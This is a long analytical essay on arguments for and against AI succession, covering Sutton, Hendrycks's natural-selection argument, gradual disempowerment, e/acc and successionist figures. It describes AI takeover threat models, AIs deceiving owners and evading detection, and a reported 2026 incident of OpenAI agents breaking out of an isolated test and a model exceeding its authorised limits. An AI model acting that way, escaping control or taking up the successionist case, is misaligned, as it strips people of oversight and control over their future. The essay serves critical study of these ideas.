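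Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to create reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. At a University of Toronto conference in 2023, according to Rifat in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it might be desirable, and even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI agents one day. A few weeks later he gave a keynote in Shanghai called "AI Succession", which the blog fishpoint includes in a list of his talks. In 2025 he set out his argument for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

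1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around inevitably gain resources and power.
5. Succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is therefore inevitable.

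Patel accepted all of this. But Sutton's conclusion would hold whether AIs replaced us or people with AI-enhanced minds ended up in charge. In the second case humans have arguably kept power, so even a sound argument for his conclusion would not show that AIs will replace us. There are also outcomes between the two. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes research on whether humans and AI might become so dependent on each other that they evolve into a single individual, much as simpler cells once combined into complex ones. The researchers thought the result would depend on how societies govern AI.

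People have sometimes stopped a technology even though no organisation speaks for all of humanity. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they later phased most of them out. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. China jailed him, and no industry developed around the practice. Both cases were easier than AI, since manufacturers could find substitutes for the chemicals and He's experiment did not shift global power. If a single superintelligence could seize power, one company or government could defeat an agreement by breaking it, and Sutton's first premise would matter a great deal. If AIs gain power slowly and in many places, there is more time to deal with whoever breaks the agreement.

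Sutton's second premise has no date, which makes it hard to refute. He may not need it, because a company could build a superintelligence without understanding intelligence. He told Patel that the universe is moving from replicated things, which people can copy without understanding them, to designed things, which people understand and can therefore change. He put children in the first group and AIs in the second. But the engineers who train a neural network do not know in detail how it reaches its answers, so today's AIs have much in common with the first group.

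The third premise combines a technical claim with a political one. Nothing suggests that human intelligence is the highest level a machine could reach. Whether researchers will stop there is their choice, and the main reason to think they won't is the first premise, that nobody can make all of them stop.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and the best support for that premise is the human conquest of the Earth. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that tigers and gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival now depends entirely on us. But this is only one case, and people had other advantages, including hands and a strong desire to control their surroundings. Among humans, intelligence is only loosely connected to power. The economist Jay Zagorsky found in 2007 that Americans with higher IQs earned more but were not clearly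 wealthier. Sutton could fairly reply that people differ far less in intelligence from one another than they do from gorillas, and that a superintelligence might be as far beyond us as we are beyond gorillas.

Even a vast advantage in intelligence leads to power only if the machine pursues power or people hand it over. Many writers on AI risk argue that a machine would pursue power because of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. Sutton's premise also needs an argument of this kind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," which Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who wrote the article, objects that the argument relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation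 are related.

The premise resembles Galton's argument in *Hereditary Genius* that a man of great ability who was eager to work would almost always rise to eminence. Galton too expected the most intelligent to rise to the top. The resemblance is no evidence that Sutton got the idea from him, since anyone who has compared people with gorillas might think of it. The premise is also only a prediction. Spearman and Hart went from measured intelligence to the rights a person should have when they imagined a minimum score for voting and having children, but Sutton's four premises include no such step.

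He comes closer to it when he discusses how people should feel about succession. He told Patel that humans should avoid "the feeling of entitlement" that comes from having been here first, and asked how much control one species on one planet should have over the future. This reasonably challenges the idea that humans own the future, but it doesn't give machines a better claim, because being more intelligent is no more obviously a reason to own the future than being here first.

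Sutton accepted that succession could turn out badly, but in September 2025 he said that people and organisations who benefit from the fear of AI were stoking it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He also said that any change should be voluntary. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a voluntary handover, in which people give all power to trustworthy AIs. Torres answers that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want AIs to take over, and that supporters of a handover have not thought about how the transition would go. The figure is rhetorical and does not come from a poll, but if large numbers of people do refuse, succession cannot be both voluntary and inevitable.

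### Whether intelligence helps a species to last

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions whether general intelligence has been shown to help species survive over long periods. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The mammals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago were small, with modest brains, and burrowing or living partly in water helped them survive. Larger brains evolved afterwards. Among living mammals, species with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, smaller litters and later weaning. Klotz adds that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that leads a species to endanger itself, for example with nuclear weapons, and that even an AI with good aims would inherit this danger.

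Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Horseshoe crabs are a whole group of species, while a typical mammal species lasts only one or two million years, so the 300,000 years that humans have existed are unremarkable. Klotz also praises cyanobacteria for lasting billions of years and filling the atmosphere with oxygen. Some geologists think this oxygen caused an ice age severe enough to threaten the cyanobacteria themselves. If they are right, a species can endanger itself without being intelligent.

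Horseshoe crabs have survived without gaining power over anything, so their record does not contradict Sutton's fourth premise, which is about power rather than survival. Klotz's argument is a better objection to the hope that machine successors would carry intelligence into the distant future, because the machines might take power and then destroy themselves.

### Natural selection among AIs

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, wrote his paper as a warning. He is alarmed that some people call an AI takeover natural, inevitable or desirable, and thinks that many of them confuse evolution with progress. In his argument the AIs that win are the ones that spread best, whether or not they are the most intelligent:

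1. AIs differ from one another.
2. New AIs resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and adapt what already works.
3. Some kinds of AI spread faster than others.
4. Natural selection will therefore act on AIs, since the geneticist Richard Lewontin showed that these three conditions are enough for it.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
6. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish, and humans could lose control of their future.

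Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish" if it spreads at the expense of humans, whether or not it intends to. He imagines some companies telling their AIs not to break the law and less scrupulous ones telling theirs not to get caught. The second kind of AI has more options, so it will generally do better, and competitors will copy it even if nobody wants a lawless AI.

Hendrycks supports the argument with the Price equation, which the American scientist George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

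Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

- z is the amount of the trait that a member of the population has, and z̄ is the average.
- w is the number of copies that a member leaves, and w̄ is the average number.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of the two, which is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies.
- Δz is the difference in the trait between a member and its copies, and E means the average over all members.

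The first term is the selection differential from the breeder's equation. The second covers everything that changes a trait between parent and offspring, including Galton's regression to the mean.

Suppose half of the AIs in use are lawless, and in each round of copying a lawful AI leaves one copy and a lawless one leaves 1.2. If z is 1 for lawless AIs and 0 for lawful ones, z̄ is the lawless share. The average number of copies is 1.1, and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05, so the first term is 0.05 ÷ 1.1, or 0.045. If the copies are exact, the second term is zero, and the lawless share rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent. After 12 rounds there are 1.2¹², or 8.9, lawless AIs for each lawful one, so about 90 per cent of the AIs are lawless.

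Developers could counter this through the second term. If they found and removed the trait in one of every ten copies of a lawless AI, the trait's share would fall to 49.1 per cent in the first round and eventually settle at 40 per cent. If they removed it from more than one copy in six, it would die out. Much therefore depends on how well developers can find lawless AIs, which will try to avoid detection if they are instructed not to get caught.

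The equation holds for every population, so it does not determine which traits will spread. If customers disliked lawless AIs, so that each left 0.8 copies for every copy left by a lawful one, the lawless share would fall from 50 per cent to about 6 in the same 12 rounds. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, calls it an unfortunate truth that "AIs will simply be more fit than humans". That is a prediction about markets and armies that cannot be derived from a formula.

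This argument has more historical links to eugenics than Sutton's does. Price published his equation from the Galton Laboratory in London. Hendrycks also cites R. A. Fisher's *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, about a third of which is a eugenic account of the decline of civilisations. But Hendrycks takes from Fisher only a theorem about the speed of adaptation, and he wants people to weaken selection among AIs, whereas Galton complained that civilisation had weakened it among people.

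Hendrycks therefore doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He recommends research on safety, giving AIs no rights for several decades, and cooperation between companies and between countries to reduce the pressure of competition. He also argues that people who hope for machine descendants in space would lose at most a few galaxies a year by slowing down, which is negligible compared with the chance of ruining the whole future through haste.

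### Breeders and strays

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or refuse to breed from them. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but people who control reproduction can select for the traits they want. GPT-4 did not compete with other models in the wild and leave GPT-5 as its offspring. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of counting breeding as "natural selection" when he argues that it applies to AI, but excluding breeding when he predicts that AIs will be selfish.

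Hendrycks had anticipated the objection, arguing that people choose between AIs under pressure from their competitors, so natural selection still operates when a company picks the most profitable AI, whatever the company would have preferred. Boudry and Friederich reply that market selection is not blind, and compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy. Flying did become much safer while airlines competed for passengers, but an AI that successfully deceives its owner goes unnoticed, unlike a plane crash.

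Unlike a dog, an AI that understood how people were choosing might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with a reason to pretend must already be selfish, so the pretence cannot explain how selfishness arose. Selection could produce selfishness only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and no designer noticed, and they see no good reason to expect that. They admit that an AI could become deceptive in some other way, and that people in a catastrophe would take little comfort from knowing that natural selection had not caused it.

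*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the domestication argument further. It argues that because people select AIs for being useful, AIs become submissive and flatter their users instead of trying to dominate them. Hendrycks had also predicted flattery, but as one of the traits that help an AI spread at people's expense. Both views may be right, because the more users trust a flattering AI, the more decisions they will leave to it, even if it doesn't want anything.

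Breeding doesn't guarantee safety either. An army could breed AIs to kill, and Boudry and Friederich would still call them domesticated, because people would control their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources, would be a grave danger.

In a 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry say they think this danger may come soon. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model might work out what it needs to replicate, then find the code and add it to itself, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic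 resistance from other bacteria. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three want human control over the reproduction of AIs to be centralised, absolute and complete.

That would require a central authority, which does not exist according to Sutton's first premise. Companies already publish some models for anyone to download, copy and alter. No central authority controls dogs either, and some run wild, but stray dogs cannot quickly make thousands of copies of themselves.

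METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to isolate them. OpenAI had lost control of what the agents did, though it could still decide which models to build next. The domestication reply is about that power to choose the next models, which resembles a breeder's, but people can still suffer a good deal of harm when a company loses control of what its existing models do.

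### Losing power without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, who wrote the essay on why successionist ideas spread, also worked on an argument in which no AI has to be selfish or seek power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
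2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
3. As institutions come to need people less, they will have less reason to serve them.
4. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to resist losses in others. For example, companies that run on AI can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.
5. Unless people do something to prevent it, they may lose their influence for good.

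Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of the third premise, because a government funded by oil has less need to tax its citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. If these cases are a guide, people who have firm rights before they lose their economic value may be able to keep them. But unlike a state that used AI for everything, Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals and army.

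Another objection is that machines do not own anything. If AI did all the work, the income would go to its owners, and a few rich humans would rule. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the owners face competition too. An owner who checks every decision will lose money to one who lets the AI decide, until owners have only formal control of their companies. This is plausible in a fast-moving market but less so where the law requires a person's signature, and people can pass more laws like that while they still have the power.

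"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence because AI might do the same work for less money. The argument owes nothing to eugenics. Galton worried that people would become less able, but here they could become much more able and still lose influence. Samuel Butler is a closer precedent, since his machines also gained power through their owners' everyday choices. Kulveit and colleagues wanted people to prevent this loss of influence, though they thought nobody yet had a workable plan.

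### The appeal to thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that started online in 2022. Its members want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. One of its founders is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who used the name Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in 2023. In a July 2022 statement of its principles, he and a co-author proposed to follow the "will of the universe". They meant a tendency in physics towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy, and they said they had no special loyalty to biological life.

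The argument has three premises: physics favours arrangements of matter that capture energy and give it off as heat; life does this well, and intelligent civilisations do it better; and machines could do it best. The supposed conclusion is that the universe is heading towards machine intelligence and that people should help it get there.

The first premise draws on the work of the physicist Jeremy England. In 2013 he derived a minimum for the entropy, roughly the disorder, that anything must produce when it copies itself:

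entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g ÷ δ)

Here g is the rate at which the thing copies itself and δ is the rate at which the copies fall apart. A molecule that copies itself once an hour and lasts four years has a g/δ ratio of about 35,000, so it must produce at least 10.5 units of entropy for each copy. If it lasted four million years, the minimum would be 24.3. It can produce much of this entropy by giving off heat.

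England's formula gives the minimum heat that must be released when something copies itself. It does not show that matter tends to copy itself. He later proposed that matter receiving energy from outside can, in some conditions, settle into arrangements that are unusually good at absorbing it, and he and his colleagues found examples in computer simulations of simple chemical systems. Nobody has shown that this applies to economies or computers.

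If the goal were to produce heat, intelligence would hardly matter. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight and gives it off again as heat, and it would do much the same if nobody lived here. That is about 6,000 times the power humanity uses. A world that banned superintelligence would also obey the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can break those laws, so they cannot be a reason to do one thing instead of another.

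More generally, the inevitability of an outcome doesn't give anyone a duty to bring it about, just as gravity gives nobody a duty to fall. And if machine intelligence were inevitable, it would arrive without a movement to promote it. A supporter of e/acc could drop the appeal to physics and argue that civilisations which capture more energy will outcompete the others. That may be true, but it is a selection argument like Hendrycks's, and he concluded that people should restrain the competition.

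Boudry and Friederich observe that many early predictions about machines relied on the outdated idea that natural selection drives life towards perfection. e/acc makes a similar argument from physics instead of biology. Julian Huxley and some other eugenicists also believed in evolutionary progress, but the belief was far more widespread than eugenics. The eugenicists wanted experts to steer evolution because they thought it was going wrong, whereas Verdon trusts the process and wants people to stop interfering.

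### What companies and governments did in 2026

If AI succession will happen whatever people choose, companies and governments should be unable to stop developing AI when they want to. But OpenAI temporarily stopped some of its work in 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September the Associated Press reported a second pause after further incidents. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

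OpenAI's decisions show that a leading company can stop, even to its own disadvantage, but not that it can stop for long or that others will follow. Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September, within days of the second pause, as one would expect from Sutton's first premise.

Dario Amodei tried to address this problem in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Neither company committed to a speed limit that would apply even if its rivals refused one. Slower progress would also only delay succession, unless people used the extra time to prevent it.

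Governments did less. On 25 September the United States announced a channel to China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with it on advanced AI. This is far short of the unified authority that Sutton noted was missing, but it is a beginning. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". This refusal makes a halt less likely, but it is poor evidence that a halt is impossible, because refusing to slow development implies being able to slow it.

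Even some people who want superintelligence argue as if humanity could choose not to build it. In an open letter of October 2026, which Torres quotes, Scott Alexander wrote that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would consign humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He would have little need to argue against a ban if nobody could impose one.

An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would leave much less time for such decisions. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an automated research intern, but its agents had needed human help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour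 tasks they completed successfully.

Independent evidence is scarcer and more mixed. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, and newer models may already do better. But both cases suggest that a lack of judgement, more than of engineering ability, would now delay an intelligence explosion.

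## Who welcomes an AI successor and who opposes it, 2015–2026

Hendrycks warned of an AI takeover because he wanted people to prevent it. Others expect a takeover and look forward to it. Some have explained why in print or in talks, but for others the main evidence that they hold this view is another person's memory of what they said at a party.

### Page and Musk

Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk were close friends until they quarrelled about AI. Fox Business, in *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, retells the quarrel from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk. In Isaacson's account, Musk said that AI might replace humans entirely unless people put safeguards in place. Page asked why that would matter, since he thought it would only be the next stage of evolution and that consciousness would be worth no less in a machine. Musk answered that human consciousness was a precious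 flicker of light in the universe that people should not let go out. Page called him a "specist", and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human.

Isaacson dates the argument in which Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist to Musk's birthday party in 2013. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* follows the *New York Times* in dating it to Musk's 44th birthday, in Napa Valley in 2015. They may have had the argument more than once. The physicist Max Tegmark heard them argue and described it in *Life 3.0* (2017), so Musk is not the only source for the charge of speciesism. According to Tegmark, Page thought that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free.

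Page seems never to have published his own account, and Musk is not a neutral witness. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that Page hoped to become "a digital god" and that OpenAI existed because of the two men's late-night talks (Fortune, 2023). Musk presents himself as humanity's defender in this story, which he told after falling out with OpenAI as well as Page.

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. Singer argued that similar interests deserve equal weight regardless of species. This is a good argument against factory farming, and would be a good one against tormenting a conscious machine. But the same principle also protects people, so opposing speciesism does not by itself give anyone a reason to let machines replace humans.

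### Effective accelerationism

Unlike Page, Guillaume Verdon put his view in writing. In his 2022 statement of e/acc's principles, he wrote that it differs from transhumanism in having no allegiance to biological life. He has also called e/acc a "meta-religion", according to Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). But an early Q&A about the movement denied that e/acc wanted to get rid of humans and called human flourishing one of its core values. Someone can hope that humans flourish and still not mind much if machines outlast them, so these texts don't show whether e/acc's founders would favor humans or machines if they had to choose.

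Samuel writes that "tech heavyweights have come on board" with e/acc. Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computer company. Sam Altman told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". All this strongly suggests that the movement is fashionable, but it is weak evidence that these men want machines to replace people. Altman's remark is a boast about speed, and much of what e/acc's followers ask for is fewer rules and more energy, which someone could want solely to benefit humans.

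### Nick Land

Verdon's movement took half its name from accelerationism, a school of thought whose most notorious writer is the British philosopher Nick Land. While teaching at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, Land described capitalism as an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human materials, and wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Two decades later he was a leading writer of the neoreactionary movement, which wants to replace democracy with states run like companies. In *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) he portrayed voters as a mob that consumes what more capable people build, and he wrote repeatedly about hereditary differences in IQ.

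In his 2014 blog post "IQ Shredders", Nick Land observed that rich cities such as Singapore attract able people, who then have very few children. He took ability to be largely hereditary, so he concluded that these cities were using up the supply of able people. He wrote that the most hard-core capitalist response would be to convert the human species into "auto-intelligenic robotized capital" before the supply ran out.

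Galton started from the same two premises in 1869, but he concluded that society should breed for ability, whereas Land's hard-core capitalist would let machines take over. Land wrote the passage partly to provoke, but it is the clearest case in this history of someone using a eugenic argument to recommend AI succession. He had already been predicting a machine takeover for about twenty years, so he did not need eugenics to reach that belief.

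Jordan Carroll, a scholar of science fiction, examines Land, among other writers, in *Speculative Whiteness* (2024). Carroll argues that the alt-right believes white people inherit an ability to imagine and build the future, while everyone else is stuck in the present. Someone who thinks the future belongs to those who can build it can easily both despise ordinary people and be enthusiastic about intelligent machines. Land fits Carroll's account imperfectly, because he expected an elite sorted more by class and test scores than by race.

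Andreessen also named Land as a patron saint and borrowed his term "techno-capital machine", but he called the machine pro-human, which is nearly the opposite of what Land meant. In his statement, Verdon argues from physics and makes no use of hereditary intelligence. Land's documented influence is therefore mostly on vocabulary. Verdon's indifference to biology resembles Land's, but he could also have got it from Moravec.

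### The "Worthy Successor" meetings

In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in San Francisco. About 100 people attended, according to a *Wired* report reprinted in part by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella believes the moral aim of advanced AI should be a mind so powerful and wise that people "would gladly prefer" it to determine the future of life in their place. He hired a $30 million mansion for the event, according to Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*. He said he organised it because the big laboratories know that AI is likely to end humanity but have incentives not to discuss it.

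Faggella thinks a worthy successor must be conscious and must keep expanding its "potentia", a word he takes from the philosopher Spinoza for the powers by which a thing persists. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who used to believe in replacement himself, describes Faggella as teaching a moral duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside. But Faggella told *Wired* that he would, if anything, slow AI down so that companies don't rush into building an unworthy successor.

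Samuel attended a second symposium, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, where she could name only the keynote speakers. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could be just a tool for people. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asked whether humanity was the best carrier. Musk had used almost the same image against Page, but he meant human consciousness, while Faggella thinks the flame can pass to another carrier without being diminished.

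People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were in the audience. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, though only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company thought humans need not survive, because AIs were trained on human writing and so the human spirit would live on in some sense. He was fine with that "on the cosmic level".

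### The moral case for a successor

The case for an AI successor has three premises. The first, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky stated in 2014 and many opponents of succession accept, is that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. The second is that AIs could have better lives than humans, with less pain, more understanding and perhaps more kindness. The third is that the amount of good in the future matters, but not who enjoys it. If these premises hold, a world of such AIs could be better than a human one, and people who prevented it would be putting their own kind ahead of a greater good.

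The first premise implies that AIs are at most our equals, so the reason for replacing anyone has to come from the third. Suppose the Earth could support either 8 billion humans, whose lives are worth one unit of well-being each, or 80 billion AIs, whose lives are worth two each. The totals are 8 billion and 160 billion, so someone who only adds up well-being would choose the AIs. That person would also have to favour killing today's people to make room for happier ones. Nearly everyone thinks that would be monstrous, because people have claims of their own, apart from how much well-being they add to the total.

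Successionists can instead argue that better minds deserve the future. Samuel reports that many of them expect AIs to become our moral superiors. But an AI that deserved the future because it was morally better than us would presumably not take the world from people who wanted to keep it.

Samuel answers that "it's always value to someone", not value from some cosmic vantage point, and that we are valuable to ourselves. If she means only that nothing is good unless it is good for somebody, a successionist can agree, since a conscious AI would be somebody. If she means that each group may judge from its own point of view, AIs may put themselves first just as humans may. Her point is strongest before anyone has built such an AI. A mind that doesn't exist has no interests, so declining to create it wrongs nobody, whereas replacing humanity would wrong billions. Once conscious AIs existed, they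 would have claims too, and switching them off might wrong them.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argued in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 that humans should stay in charge because they built civilisation. He called this attitude "human chauvinism", a term Moravec had used as an insult. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* agrees with his conclusion but objects that he never said what is valuable about humans. Ball's argument answers Sutton's complaint about entitlement, because building something gives a better claim to it than being there first. But the argument would weaken if AIs did most of the later building.

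In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that for a future without humans to be worth having, he would want the AIs to be conscious, to exist as individuals, and to care about things like art and philosophy. High intelligence doesn't guarantee any of these. A civilisation of unconscious machines would also lack what Faggella wants a successor to carry on. But consciousness is very hard to check for, because language models learn from human writing and can describe feelings whether or not they have any.

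Even if AIs met all his conditions, Alexander felt some resistance to them replacing humanity. He imagined an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the solar system. Even if the aliens were conscious, cultured and wise, he thought people would be right to fight them. The example separates whether a being matters from whether it may take what belongs to others, two questions that Page's charge of speciesism conflates.

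### Replacement, merger and coexistence

The aliens resemble only one kind of successor, a separate AI built from scratch. Other people hope for a merger, in which humans become posthuman through implants or uploading. A third possibility is coexistence, in which ordinary humans go on living alongside posthumans or AIs.

Many transhumanists want to merge with AI to avoid being replaced by it. Altman wrote in 2017 that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out how to merge successfully. According to Torres, he has signed up with Nectome, a start-up that hopes to preserve brains for later digitisation. Dario Amodei has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, but that they carry risks. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026) objects to treating transhumanism and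 antihumanism as two aspects of the same thing.

Torres predicts that posthumans would not keep useless, resource-hungry humans for long, and this applies to merger as well as to coexistence. Torres adds that some people may see ethical reasons to get rid of us. Yudkowsky, for example, once wondered aloud whether humans were "kind of too sad in some ways".

Uselessness alone does not support this conclusion. Societies look after people who will never work again, and many people want chimpanzees to survive although they have no use for them. Sparing humans could also take very few resources. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so posthumans could leave us that share and keep the rest.

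Yudkowsky made the best reply on Torres's side. He pointed out in 2024 that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune was $77, and that Arnault would not send a stranger $77 just because he could afford it. Even if sparing people would take few resources, those in power will do it only if they care about them at least a little. An AI built from scratch might not care at all, whereas a posthuman who used to be human might have parents, children and friends who had stayed as they were, and would have some reason to care. This reason might fade over many generations, and caring may not be enough, since our concern for chimpanzees has not stopped people from clearing their forests.

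Torres is right that coexistence would be fragile, but the claim that humans would "obviously" die out holds only if posthumans are both greedy and indifferent. If the prediction were correct, supporters of coexistence would be guilty of recklessness, which is still a serious charge.

### Musk's "bootloader" posts

Musk has compared humans to a bootloader for AI since 2014, but his tone has changed. A bootloader's work ends once the main system is running, so the metaphor implies that humans will have no further task. On 3 August 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. On 2 April 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appeared to be so, without expressing hope or regret. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes both posts. By October 2026 he was calling the spread of superintelligence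 to the stars a "great success condition" for a bootloader.

In between, he often spoke of merging with AI. In an interview excerpted by organism.earth, he called humans the bootloader for AI and said the best case was that "we effectively merge" with it. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* quotes a later remark that less than 1 per cent of intelligence will eventually be biological, and that biological intelligence could serve as a "backstop" in case digital intelligence proves brittle. That gives AIs a reason to keep humans only until engineers make digital intelligence more robust.

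Critics took Musk's October post as a confession. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk had thrown his mask on a bonfire. Torres reprints both reactions, along with a post in which Ball says Musk claimed that we are building a successor species. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had already concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk did not much care whether humans survived so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder reading, noting that he continued to warn about the risks of AI.

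About two weeks after the post, a conversation between Musk and Isaacson came out. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* reports that Musk thought humans could not stay in control if there were a million times more digital intelligence than biological intelligence. "So I hope the AI is nice to us", he said. He suggested that people write more hopeful stories about AI, because AIs learn from what is online. He imagined AI as a friendly assistant or a gardener.

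This counts against the reading that Musk wants humans gone, because an AI can only be nice to people who are still alive. It is consistent with his believing that humans will inevitably lose control and hoping that AI will treat them kindly afterwards. But in the October post he describes success without mentioning human survival. Together, his statements suggest that he still hopes humans will survive but no longer treats their survival as a condition of success.

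### How common the view is

Evidence of how many people welcome an AI successor is mostly anecdotal. In 2025 the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier told Vox that young AI scientists at a lunch in Palo Alto had said they would never have a "bio baby", because devotion to a human child would distract them from the AI of the future. Lanier suspected that one of them was using philosophy to put off a partner who wanted children. He told David A. Price, for a *Wall Street Journal* essay on "cheerful apocalyptics", that few people held such beliefs, but that they had so much influence that "it's not something one can ignore" (summarised in Landymore, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*).

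According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price interviewed Sutton, who said "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button that could turn a child off.

In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay published by OpenAI, Ball says that a related vision of the future, the end of human primacy, is the one he meets most often, usually whispered or implied. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco consider rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes, though she had lived there for only three weeks. Both describe people who expect to lose control or are resigned to it, and most of them may not welcome it. Ball and Faggella treat silence as a sign of agreement, which is risky because people who have never thought about succession are silent too.

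Andrew Critch, who has worked on AI risk for years, gave rough figures from memory for the AI professionals with whom he had discussed extinction. A little over 5 per cent had argued that human extinction by AI would be morally acceptable, and about another 5 per cent that it would be good. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten may have taken the figure of "5-10%" of people in AI development from Critch. His sample was not random, and people with unusual views on extinction may be especially keen to discuss it.

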